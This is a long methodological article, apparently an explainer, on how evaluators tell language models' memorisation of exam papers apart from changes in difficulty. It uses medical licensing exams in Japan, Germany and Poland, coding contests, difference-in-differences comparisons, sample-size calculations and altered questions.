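| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 379 (96.4%) | 385 (96.3%) |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | July 2025 | 374 (95.2%) | 384 (96.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June or July 2025 | 385 (98.0%) | 386 (96.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | August 2025 | 377 (95.9%) | 385 (96.3%) |

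All four models passed both papers easily. In 2025 the pass mark for the larger part of the examination was 221 out of 300. A preparation school estimated the average student's score at about 230. The models scored around 290.

No model's accuracy differed significantly between the two years. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, scoring 1.5 points higher on the old paper, with a rough 95% interval from about one point lower to nearly four points higher. Students seem to have found the 2025 paper easier, since at least 90% of them answered correctly on 60% of its questions, compared with 51% of the 2019 questions. Similar scores on the two papers therefore don't rule out that memorisation helped the models on the old one. Liu and colleagues did not check for memorisation, and treat the 2025 results as their main finding.

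The study also reports accuracy of about 99% for three of the models on general questions, which mostly test factual knowledge, and concludes that the models have almost textbook-level mastery of basic medicine. Its counts for the separate years do not support this, because they add up to 300 general questions and the study divided by 293. GPT-5 got 146 of 149 right in 2025 and 144 of 151 in 2019, which makes 290 of 300, or 96.7%. With the right total, none of the four models reaches 97%, and GPT-5's accuracy on general questions is within a point of its accuracy on clinical ones.

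More importantly for contamination, Liu and colleagues claim that none of the models had prior access to the 2025 paper. They base this on the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's official release of the questions and answers on 28 April 2025, four weeks after the latest of the four models' cutoffs. But 10,282 candidates had already sat the paper on 8 and 9 February, according to the ministry's press release of 14 March, *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025). The stated cutoffs of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fall before those two days, so the claim holds for their pre-training regardless of the April release date.

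Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, has a March 2025 cutoff, so material about the paper could have entered its training text for up to seven weeks after the sitting. The ministry had published some official information about the answers by then, in a March press release saying that markers would accept more than one option for question 28 of section E.

Preparation schools also had the questions before the official release. One such school, M3E, reviewed the paper in *第119回医師国家試験・総評* (2025). The review is undated, but it tells candidates to rest after their efforts and reads as if written soon after the exam. The school surveyed all 400 questions and judged the paper harder than the previous year's, especially in clinical medicine, so it almost certainly had the questions in some form.

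The best evidence that the questions were available before their official release is M3 Education's *国試119* (2025), a book apparently from the same company. It explains every question on the paper in 535 pages, gives the share of candidates who answered each one correctly, and comes with separate booklets of the questions and photographs. Japan's National Diet Library dates it to April 2025 but doesn't give a day. Even if it came out on 30 April, nobody could have written and printed it in the two days after the official release. The company must have had the questions weeks earlier, very probably in March.

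The review discusses the paper in general terms and the book is printed, so neither shows that anyone had posted the questions and answers where a web crawler could collect them before the end of March. Part of the paper may have been in Claude Opus 4.1's pre-training data, but there is no sign that this raised its score. It got 385 questions right, the same number as GPT-5, whose stated cutoff was more than four months before the exam.

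All four models could have seen the 2025 paper in post-training. If June is the right release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the earliest of them came out seven weeks after the ministry put the complete paper and key online, and nobody outside the companies knows what the post-training data contained. The dates support only a narrower claim than the one Liu and colleagues make, which is that three of the models were not pre-trained on the 2025 paper, provided their stated cutoffs are accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 may have seen some of it in pre-training. To rule out exposure in post-training, Liu and colleagues would have had to wait for the next annual paper or test older models, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

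### Leaks that the dates miss

Testing a model can leak the exam. If researchers type questions into a chat service and the company trains later models on users' conversations, the questions enter the training data even if no website published them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a systematic review of research on closed models, calls this indirect data contamination and warns that it can affect a model that was uncontaminated after its initial training. The review also found that researchers had leaked data when they could have avoided it.

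Liu and colleagues avoided the 2018 and 2024 examinations, which they had used in earlier studies, to reduce contamination. They then entered the whole 2025 exam paper into four companies' chat services. They describe the settings for web search and for memory between chats, but these are separate from any setting that controls whether a company may train on what users type.

The answers can leak too, depending on how the researchers mark the responses. Liu and colleagues had two people mark them in a spreadsheet, so the answer key stayed out of the chats. Patel and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, mark written answers, giving it the case, question, reference answer and marking guide each time. Marking answers this way gives a company the complete item. Whether the company may train on it depends on the terms of service, which evaluators should check before submitting any questions.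 Evaluators can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

Exam questions behind a paywall may still end up in a model's training data. Patel and colleagues tested models on 980 mock questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, taken from the official practice material and a commercial provider. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% on the lowest of the three levels. The questions were proprietary, paywalled and fairly new, but Patel and colleagues could not rule out that people had paraphrased or discussed them on public websites. Their own paper makes some of the questions public, because its appendix prints ones that GPT-5 got wrong, along with the correct answers and explanations.

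Mock papers are also harder to date than real ones because they have no exam day. The evaluator has to find out when they first went on sale, and a provider may reuse old questions in a new edition. Patel and colleagues took some of their material from 2024 and 2025 editions, but the newest model they tested dates from 18 November 2025. Using recent material therefore helps less with that model than with the older ones.

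Some question sets do not allow a comparison by date. Li and colleagues built 67 case studies from audiology textbooks and casebooks published between 2020 and 2023. All four models they tested were newer than these books, so the models could have seen any of the cases. Li and colleagues therefore call a comparison by date "uninformative", and they did not test whether the models could reproduce the texts.

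They argue instead that the pattern of errors does not look like memorisation. The models made serious errors in about 35% of their interpretations of hearing tests, where familiarity with the textbook should have helped. On 16 cases chosen because the models did badly, the models made serious errors in 52 of 64 interpretations, while two audiologists made them in only one of 32. This is good evidence that memorisation did not make up for the models' weaknesses, but it is little help in judging whether memorisation explains their better results. For example, 98% of their treatment recommendations passed, and the textbooks may well contain those recommendations too.

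The same study also compares questions by source instead of date, which may bear on contamination. On 150 multiple-choice questions from websites and public exam preparation materials, the eight models scored between 95% and 99%. On 206 from textbooks and casebooks, they scored between 35% and 72%. Both sets are multiple-choice, so the format cannot explain the gap. The models may have trained on the web questions, or the web questions may be much easier. An evaluator with no recent exam paper could also compare questions by source, but would need evidence that the two groups were equally hard for people.

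### How long a paper stays new

Every new sitting eventually falls before the training cutoff of newer models. This happened quickly with the 2025 physics olympiad. Huang says that only one earlier evaluation on that exam, by Qiu and colleagues, was both free of contamination and marked by people. Their agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 23.5 points out of 30. Huang's agent used a newer model and scored 30. The extra 6.5 points may come from a better model, a better agent or exposure to the problems, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

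When a table ranks models on one fixed exam, some of the apparent progress may come from contamination, because each newer model has had more opportunity to train on the paper than older models. Marking stored responses again doesn't cause this problem, because a model's answers to a paper set after its training cutoff remain good evidence about that model, however many copies of the paper appear later. Li and colleagues stored the responses they collected in August 2025 and had a model released that November grade them.

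To measure progress fairly, an evaluator needs an exam paper newer than every model being compared. The evaluator therefore has to retest the older models on each new sitting, which is possible only while their developers still offer those exact versions.

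## Telling memorisation apart from a harder paper

Once an evaluator knows from the dates which sittings a model could have trained on, they can make an old-new comparison by scoring the model on one paper from before its training cutoff and one from after it. A model that memorised the old paper should do worse on the new one, but so should a model that memorised nothing if the new paper is harder. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the evaluator can estimate how far the score would have fallen without it.

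### What changes from one paper to the next

Examiners write new questions for each sitting and cannot hold the difficulty exactly constant. The mix of question types also varies, which can greatly affect models' scores. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, tested thirteen models on text-only questions and also tested the eight that accept images on questions with images. On the first of the two exams they used, Claude Opus 4.6 got 99.3% of the text-only questions right and 82.5% of those with images. Mistral Large 3 got 94.5% and 46.2%, while students scored only seven points lower on the questions with images. If the share of image questions rose by ten percentage points at the next sitting, the students' average would fall by 0.7 points, Claude's score by 1.7 and Mistral's by 4.8, even if neither model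 had memorised any questions.

The syllabus and the facts also change. If a medical society revises a treatment guideline in July, a model whose training text ends in June may answer an October question about that treatment wrongly, because the model learned the old recommendation. That error reflects a real gap in the model's knowledge, but it is unrelated to whether the model memorised past papers.

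Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that models can do worse on later questions even when they can't have memorised any of the answers. They had five models forecast real events, and kept only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, which is the pattern evaluators usually take as a sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie attribute it to recency, since a model knows more about the months near its cutoff than about later ones. When they restricted all five models to the same five months, the gaps almost disappeared.

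They also prove that no amount of further data of this kind from one model alone can separate memorisation from recency. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did 1.6 points better on periods it might have trained on than on later ones, with an interval from about five points worse to nearly nine better. The study does not treat even the top of that interval as an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

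Similar scores on the old and new papers are no more conclusive than a drop. An easier new paper can offset the advantage a model gets from remembering the old one, as may have happened with Japan's medical examination. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that rewording the questions can also remove the gap between old and new ones.

### Subtracting the drop of other models

The remedy is to give both papers to some other models whose cutoffs fall after both sittings. These comparison models could have trained on either paper, so memorisation gives them no particular reason to do worse on the new one. If they do worse anyway, the new paper is probably harder, and the size of their drop is an estimate of how much harder. The evaluator subtracts it from the drop of the target model, whose cutoff falls between the two sittings:

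excess drop = (target's old score − target's new score) − (comparison models' old score − comparison models' new score)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Suppose the target scores 80% on the old paper and 70% on the new one, while the comparison models average 90% and 84%. The target fell by ten points and the others by six, so we estimate that having the old paper in the training data raised the target's score on it by four points. The comparison models don't have to match the target's ability, because the subtraction removes any constant gap.

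The estimate depends on three assumptions.

1. The target could have trained on the old paper and could not have trained on the new one. Post-training on newer material breaks this, because a model that has seen both papers has no reason to drop. So does a cutoff that comes too soon after the old sitting, since revision sites need time to copy a paper and web crawlers need time to find the copies. Either way the estimate comes out too low.
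2. The comparison models got equal help from memory on both papers. An older paper has usually been online for longer. If the comparison models remember it better, their own drop contains some memorisation, and the evaluator subtracts too much.
3. Without memorisation, the target and the comparison models would have dropped by the same number of points.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. The revised guideline, for example, can violate it, because the target learned the old recommendation while the comparison models, which have later cutoffs, may have learned the new one. If so, only the target loses marks on the October question, and the formula counts the loss as memorisation. An evaluator can reduce the problem by dropping questions that depend on anything that changed between the two cutoffs.

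A drop of one point also means different things at different score levels. If a harder paper increases errors by half, a model that was getting 10% wrong drops by five points and a model that was getting 2% wrong drops by one. Subtracting one drop from the other leaves four points that look like memorisation but come only from the second model being closer to the ceiling. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) fits a curve instead of subtracting. It scores about twenty reference models on two sets of questions, plots one score against the other, and uses the curve to predict the target model's score on the first set from its score on the second. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the second set should score 37% on the first but actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. The two sets could equally well be an old and a new sitting of an exam. Contaminated reference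 models do some harm here too, but they make the method less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated.

Evaluators can partly test the third assumption by repeating the whole calculation for pairs of sittings that are both before the target's cutoff, or both after every model's cutoff. The excess should be about zero. If it varies by three points across these pairs, a three-point excess at the cutoff is not evidence of memorisation.

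### What the method finds on programming problems

Programming contests suit such comparisons because they supply many dated problems. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic use of training cutoffs as a natural experiment. Horace He had already noticed that GPT-4's performance collapsed on recent Codeforces problems, but in a sample of only twenty. Roberts and colleagues collected more than ten years of problems from both Codeforces and Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles, and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on them. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021.

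They used a regression rather than comparison models. For each problem, they recorded the site's difficulty rating and a rough count of how often the problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers post their solutions. The regression allowed the effects of both to differ before and after the cutoff. Problems with more copies on GitHub had higher pass rates, but only if they were older than the cutoff. A general rise in difficulty would not produce that pattern, since it would lower the scores on new problems regardless of how many copies they had. However, newer problems had had less time to collect copies, which makes an association among them harder to find. With an exam, an evaluator could count the revision sites that print each question.

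Zhang and Stadie applied the subtraction to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 dated contest problems. They used problems from the 160 days before and after each model's cutoff, about 200 on each side. GPT-4o's score fell nine points more than the comparison models' scores across its cutoff, about October 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 9.5 points more across its own cutoff, about April 2024. Neither model showed a significant excess drop at the other's cutoff or at four other dates. This is good evidence that the method can detect memorisation. The Claude result is weaker because its interval just includes zero once the problems are separated by difficulty.

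Zhang and Stadie seem to be wrong about the cutoff of one comparison model, DeepSeek-R1. They say that the comparison models' cutoffs fall after the last problem, which dates from April 2025. *Test of Time* lists DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as October 2023, or July 2024 for the later version. The choice of comparison model hardly changes GPT-4o's excess, which is 8.6 points against DeepSeek-R1 alone and 9.4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

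The choice of comparison models can matter much more than that. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a training cutoff that predates all the problems, so it cannot have memorised any of them, and in that respect it is the ideal comparison. Measured against it, the GPT-4o models have an excess of 14.5 to 16.8 points. But GPT-4 was weak at these problems, and its scores did not follow the same ups and downs over time, so Zhang and Stadie do not trust the larger number. They call this the weak-control trap.

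GPT-5 went the other way. Its excess at its own cutoff was minus 11.9 points, as if having trained on the older problems had hurt it. A likely reason is that later contests are harder and a stronger model loses less on hard problems than the comparison models did. Zhang and Stadie treat the result as a failed comparison, which seems right. (Their explanation is that the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, but by their own formula that would make the excess positive.)

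Suitable models can be hard to find. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) borrow a test that examiners use to find questions that one group of people finds easier than another group of the same ability. They grouped models by whether each could have seen a given set of questions. For nine of the eleven question sets in one collection, all twelve models could have seen the questions. With 69 models, there were a few that could not have, but they were old and much weaker, and the estimated effect for one set of maths questions changed from positive to negative depending on how the questions were weighted. The estimate became stable only when Xiao and Cheng chose a set released near the middle of the range of the models' training cutoffs, so that both groups contained models of similar ability.

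With many models and many question sets, researchers can run the subtraction as a regression with a separate term for every item and every year. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) did this for models with different cutoff years and several public question sets, and found that the models did not become more likely to answer correctly once a set was public.

### The German medical licensing exams

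The fullest attempt to tell memorisation apart from a harder paper on a real exam is the study by Cirkel and colleagues, published in August 2026. They worked with the IMPP, the institute that sets Germany's medical licensing exams. It gave them every paper from 2019 to 2024 for two exams, which students take after their second and fifth years. Each exam has 320 five-option multiple-choice questions and takes place twice a year, so there were 24 papers. After removing questions that the examiners had struck out, they had 7,485 restricted-access questions. They also had the share of students who answered each one correctly.

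They ran thirteen models in February and March 2026, with no web search or other tools, and asked each question once. The comparisons across all thirteen use text-only questions. Many questions on the second exam come in series about one patient, and if one question in a series had an image, they also left out all the later ones. This left an average of about 270 questions per sitting for each exam.

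Three of the models have stated cutoffs between the spring sitting of 2024, in March and April, and the autumn sitting, in October. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B have June cutoffs, and Google's Gemma 3 has an August one. The table gives the change in accuracy from spring to autumn, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the study reports them.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First exam | Second exam |
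|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | June 2024 | −0.22 (−4.32 to +3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to +4.04) |
| gpt-oss-120B | June 2024 | −0.14 (−3.57 to +3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to +0.14) |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −0.86 (−7.84 to +6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to +4.01) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | – | −2.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | – | −2.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | – | −3.76 |

On the first exam, the changes for all thirteen models were centred near zero. On the second, gpt-oss-120B's score fell by 3.35 points. Taken alone, that fall would look a little suspicious, because its interval includes zero by only 0.14 points, although Cirkel and colleagues say all six intervals "comfortably include zero". But most of the fall seems to be explained by the exam itself, since the comparison models fell by 2.88 points on average. That leaves an excess of about half a point for gpt-oss-120B, with a rough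 interval of about four points either way. The excess for Gemma 3 is roughly zero, and gpt-oss-20B fell by nearly two points less than the comparison models. Cirkel and colleagues conclude that the autumn paper was harder for every model.

The comparison figures conflict with others in the same study. Across the twelve sittings of the second exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on text-only questions stayed between 98.10% and 100%, so it cannot have fallen by the reported 2.26 points between two of them. GPT-5.4 stayed between 96.54% and 100%, so it cannot have fallen by 3.76 points. These two falls may be for the whole exam, including questions with images. Going by the ranges, the three comparison models fell by at most 2.8 points on average on text-only questions. gpt-oss-120B therefore fell by at least half a point more than they did, and by the full 3.35 points more if they did not fall at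 all. Even that could be due to chance, and the half point is not a precise result.

The assumptions hold only in part. The gpt-oss cutoff came two to three months after the spring sitting, so copies had little time to spread. OpenAI and Google released the three models in 2025, so post-training could have included the autumn paper too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff is only three months after the autumn sitting, so it may have had more chance to learn the spring paper than the autumn one. Each of these problems would hide memorisation. Any guideline that changed during the summer would instead make the target models look contaminated.

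Cirkel and colleagues ran a second check that works for all thirteen models. If old questions spread across the web over the years, models should do better on older papers. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between date and accuracy across each exam's twelve sittings. A negative correlation means the model tended to score higher on older papers. On the first exam, the correlations ranged from −0.586 for GPT-5.4 to +0.357 for gpt-oss-20B, and on the second from −0.336 for Mistral Large 3 to +0.322 for gpt-oss-120B.

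The value for GPT-5.4 is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance with twelve sittings, but among 26 correlations, chance would produce about one that strong. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the first exam varied only between 98.9% and 100%, so the ranking depends on differences of three questions or fewer per paper. The check also has no comparison built in, so a steady change in difficulty over the years could create a correlation or cancel one. A model that had learned all twelve papers equally well would show no correlation.

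A null result was likely, because the IMPP has never openly published these questions. Exam-preparation companies reproduce them under licence, but only for paying subscribers. Cirkel and colleagues accept that students may have posted some of the material and that paraphrases may exist on other sites. Their findings are consistent with low contamination, but also with moderate contamination, which the test could not have detected.

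### How many questions it takes

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share *p* right on *n* questions, the standard error, or typical chance error, of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between its scores on two papers with *n* questions each, the standard error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

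Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for significance and 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the drop to detect. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation. At 95% accuracy, detecting a two-point drop takes about 1,900 questions on each side, and a five-point drop takes about 300. These are slightly optimistic, because a model that falls from 95% has a larger chance error on the new paper. Allowing for that raises the numbers to about 2,200 and 430.

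The table turns the formula round and gives the smallest drop that a comparison of two papers can reliably detect, in percentage points.

| Questions on each paper | At 95% accuracy | At 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (a small maths competition) | 16 | 36 |
| 200 (the Multistate Bar Examination) | 6 | 14 |
| 270 (text-only questions on one German paper) | 5 | 12 |
| 400 (Japan's medical examination) | 4 | 10 |
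| 1,900 | 2 | 5 |

Reaching 1,900 text-only questions from the German exam alone would take seven sittings, or three and a half years of papers, on each side of a cutoff.

High accuracy makes memorisation harder to find, even though the detectable drops in this table are smaller for more accurate models, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little to gain from memory. If a model answers a share *p* of unseen questions correctly and remembers the answers to a share *f* of the old paper, memory adds only *f*(1 − *p*) to its score. On the second German exam, gpt-oss-120B averaged about 94%, so memorising every answer on the spring paper would have raised its score there by only six points. The interval that Cirkel and colleagues report implies a smallest detectable drop of about five points, so the comparison would probably have caught the memorisation only if it covered about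 nine-tenths of the spring paper. Memorising half would have added three points, well below the smallest detectable drop.

Memorisation is easier to detect in a weaker model. With the same 270 questions, a model that gets 60% of unseen questions right would show a detectable drop in score if it had memorised about 30% of the old paper. But evaluators mostly want to know about the strongest models.

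Subtracting the comparison models' drop adds their chance error to the target's. With a single comparison model that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the number of questions needed to detect a two-point effect doubles to about 3,700 a side. But models tend to miss the same questions, so Miller recommends taking the difference between two models question by question, which cancels the error they share. If their results correlate at 0.5, the number needed falls back to 1,900 a side. Averaging several comparison models also reduces the error.

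Linked questions make an exam score less precise. More than half the questions on the second German exam belong to a series about one patient, and a model that misunderstands the case may get several wrong. Miller found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had about sixteen questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on another, which had three or four.

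A competition with 30 problems is too small for reliably detecting anything but a large drop in score. A model that scored 95% on the old paper would have to get about five more problems wrong on the new one, and a model that scored 50% about eleven more. Running the model many times on each problem helps only partly, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which problems the organisers chose. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. That would reduce the smallest detectable drop for a model at 50% from 36 points to 21.

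### Students' scores as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators can also use the people who sat the exam as a comparison. Their average score can show whether a paper was harder, and it has almost no sampling error. The German data cover 119,878 sittings, or about 5,000 students per paper. Unlike the comparison models, the students had not seen the paper beforehand.

Human averages are an imperfect measure of a paper's difficulty, though. One year's students may be stronger than the next year's, and the autumn candidates may include more people who failed in spring. Students also keep up with the syllabus, so a question on a new guideline may be no harder for them, while a model whose training cutoff came before the guideline may get it wrong.

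The bigger difficulty is that students and models find different questions hard. Cirkel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the share of students who missed each text-only question and the share of models that did. It was 0.318 on the first exam and 0.333 on the second, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. (The models got most questions right, and questions that every model gets right are all tied, so the figure probably understates the agreement somewhat.)

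The second exam had 197 text-only questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly. GPT-5.4 got 95.9% of these right, compared with 98.0% of all text-only questions. The exam also had 323 that at least two of the ten largest models missed. Students got 63% of those right, not far below their overall average of 75%. Only 40 questions were in both groups.

This can lead an evaluator to miss memorisation or to see it where there is none. Suppose an extra tenth of the new paper consists of questions that students find hard. The students' average falls by more than five points and GPT-5.4's score by 0.2. An evaluator who expected the model to fall as far as the students would think it had done remarkably well on the new paper, and could miss five points of memorisation on the old one. If the extra tenth instead consists of questions that models find hard, the students fall by about one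 point, while GLM-5, an open-weight model that got only 52% of those questions right, falls by more than four. GLM-5 would then seem to have gained three points from memorising the old paper. The second example is somewhat extreme, because those questions were classed as hard for models partly on the basis of GLM-5's own mistakes.

Such differences may partly average out over a whole paper, so students' scores are still useful for spotting a sitting that was unusually hard or easy for everyone. But the scores are a poor basis for a correction of two or three points, the size of the effect at issue on the German exams. Models similar to the target model in overall accuracy and skill with images are a better basis for that correction, because they are more likely to lose marks on the same questions.

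## Rewording published questions and writing new ones

When the recent exam papers are confidential, or the model is newer than all of them, an evaluator can change published questions or write new ones and see whether the score falls. A reworded question keeps the same task and answer. An altered question has different options, numbers or answer format, so the task may change. Larger changes leave less of the question that the model could have memorised, but they also add reasons for a lower score that are unrelated to memorisation.

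### From light changes to heavy ones

Suppose the earlier question about the beekeeper with burning feet has four options. The correct one is alcohol-related neuropathy, a form of nerve damage. The others are diabetic neuropathy, Guillain-Barré syndrome and a trapped nerve at the ankle.

The smallest change is to reorder the options. A model that has memorised only the letter of the answer then gets the question wrong. But models can also favour certain letters or positions regardless of what the options contain. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias in its review of earlier work. If the official answers are often in the positions a model favours, reordering also lowers its score. Averaging over several random orders mostly removes this problem.

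Rewording a question prevents a model from answering it by word-for-word recall, but it can also lose details that examiners usually include for a reason. For example, if the rewriter forgets to mention that the physical examination was otherwise normal, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes weakness, becomes harder to rule out. A lower score can therefore mean that the new version is vaguer. A rewriter can also make a question easier by accident, which would hide memorisation.

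Some changes to names and numbers are harmless. The diagnosis stays the same if the beekeeper becomes a locksmith or turns 61, but the old answer is probably wrong if he drinks a glass of wine a month instead of a bottle a day. In a maths problem, new numbers are meant to change the answer, and a lower score may only mean that the arithmetic got harder. Swapping a drug's brand name for its generic name, as Gallifant and colleagues did, also tests whether the model knows both names.

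A larger change is to replace the correct option with "none of the others". A model that has memorized the phrase "alcohol-related neuropathy" then can't find it among the options. But the model must now reject every listed diagnosis instead of choosing the best one, even though the question is about the *most likely* diagnosis. Without the alcohol option, a doctor might reasonably choose diabetic neuropathy, since the question doesn't mention the man's blood sugar.

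If the evaluator removes the answer options, the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. It can't work by elimination, and a blind guess no longer succeeds a quarter of the time. A grader also has to decide whether a broad answer such as "peripheral neuropathy" deserves the mark.

Finally, the evaluator can write new questions to the examiners' specification, which sets out the topics and the kinds of task. The model cannot have memorised the new questions, though its training data may include similar ones. Examiners know from candidates' results how hard an old question was, but no candidates have answered the new ones, so the model may score lower on them just because they are harder.

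### Memorised answers can survive rewording

A model may have memorised the original questions even if its score stays the same on reworded ones. An experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, shows why. They had a language model reword the test questions of MMLU, trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions sixteen times over, and tested both models on the originals.

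The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 45.3% to 88.5%, and the 13-billion-parameter version's from 54.8% to 89.9%. When the options in the training set were reworded too, the scores were 82.0% and 85.9%. Training on Chinese translations of both questions and options still gave 74.3% and 80.9%.

A search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded questions. Yang and colleagues' procedure made this result likely, because it rewrote a question again whenever an overlap search could still match it. Still, the result shows that a developer can train on a reworded version of an entire exam and truthfully report no overlap.

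Yang and colleagues also built a better search method. It uses embeddings to shortlist the training examples closest in meaning to a test question, then has GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same question. It found rewordings of 76 of the 14,042 MMLU questions in one post-training collection, and of 769 of the 5,000 test problems from a competition mathematics set in another. One test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the matching training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Such a match could be accidental, because there are only a few ways to word that question.

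The models in this experiment learned from one wording of the questions and answered another. There is no obvious reason this should work in only one direction, so a model that memorised the official question may well answer an evaluator's rewording from memory. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because sixteen passes through the test questions is extreme. Even so, reworded questions can only reveal memorisation that depends on the original wording.

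### Replacing the answer with "none of the others"

Replacing the correct option avoids this problem, because the memorised answer is no longer there to choose. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tried this on sixteen models, using 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 Spanish questions at university entrance level that had never been published.

The models' average accuracy fell from about 66% to 30% on MMLU in English, and from about 69% to 38% on the unpublished questions in Spanish. The relative losses were 57% and 50%, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger loss on MMLU, the public set, as a sign of contamination.

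The models lost 31 points on the unpublished questions, which they had almost certainly not memorised, and 36 on MMLU. Nearly nine-tenths of the MMLU loss therefore seems to come from the substitution itself. The remaining four points or so could reflect memorisation, or differences between the two sets in subject and difficulty.

According to the study, the substitution makes questions harder because a model has to reject every other option, and it has probably learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is seldom right. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model was avoiding "none of the others" and didn't just lack the knowledge to answer.

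Sánchez Salido and colleagues also report that models lost more on questions in their original language than on translations, as would be expected if the original questions were in the training data. But their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, the average relative loss was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the Spanish exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

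Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same substitution in medical questions from MedQA. They altered 100 questions, and a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now the correct option in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, with a prompt telling them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
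|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models' losses were between those of o3-mini and Llama. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both forms, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. I think that conclusion is too strong, because the substitution also changes what counts as a correct choice. A person who knows the medicine well might also hesitate to reject four plausible options. Neither study gave the altered questions to people, so we don't know how many points people would lose. Bedi and colleagues also had no unpublished questions for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each drop in score came from memorisation and how much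 from the substitution itself.

The clinician's check matters for other studies too, because if nearly a third of such substitutions fail it, a test-taker who knew everything could lose many marks on an unchecked set. The usual design also makes "none of the others" the right answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose that option would score 100%. Evaluators could control for this by replacing a *wrong* option with "none of the others" in half the questions.

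### The Polish medical exams

Lasik and colleagues applied several of these changes to a collection of more than 38,000 five-option questions from real Polish exams. The questions come from the final exams for medical and dental graduates, including their English versions, and from the specialist exams for doctors, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. In June 2026 the team reported results for 21 models that anyone can download, but they did not test the leading commercial models.

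The researchers changed about two-thirds of the questions, in four ways. Some original questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1 and 2" as options. In the altered version, the model has to list the true statements itself. Others have options like "A and B are correct", which the researchers removed so that the model has to name every correct option. In a third group, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". In the remaining altered questions, they removed all the options.

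The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These averages leave out the questions without options. On the final exam for medical graduates, its scores were:

| Change | Polish: original | Polish: altered | English: original | English: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the true statements | 84% | 63% | 84% | 63% |
| Name every correct option | 83% | 55% | 82% | 51% |
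| "None of the answers is correct" | 88% | 53% | 89% | 57% |

A model could lose this much without having memorised anything. One of the study's examples has three statements about the side effects of chemotherapy, of which 1 and 2 are true. In the original, a model that knows statement 3 is false can rule out three of the five options. That leaves "1, 2" and "2 only", so it then has to judge only statement 1. In the altered version, it must judge all three statements correctly. If it judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, its chance of getting the mark falls from about 81% to 73%.

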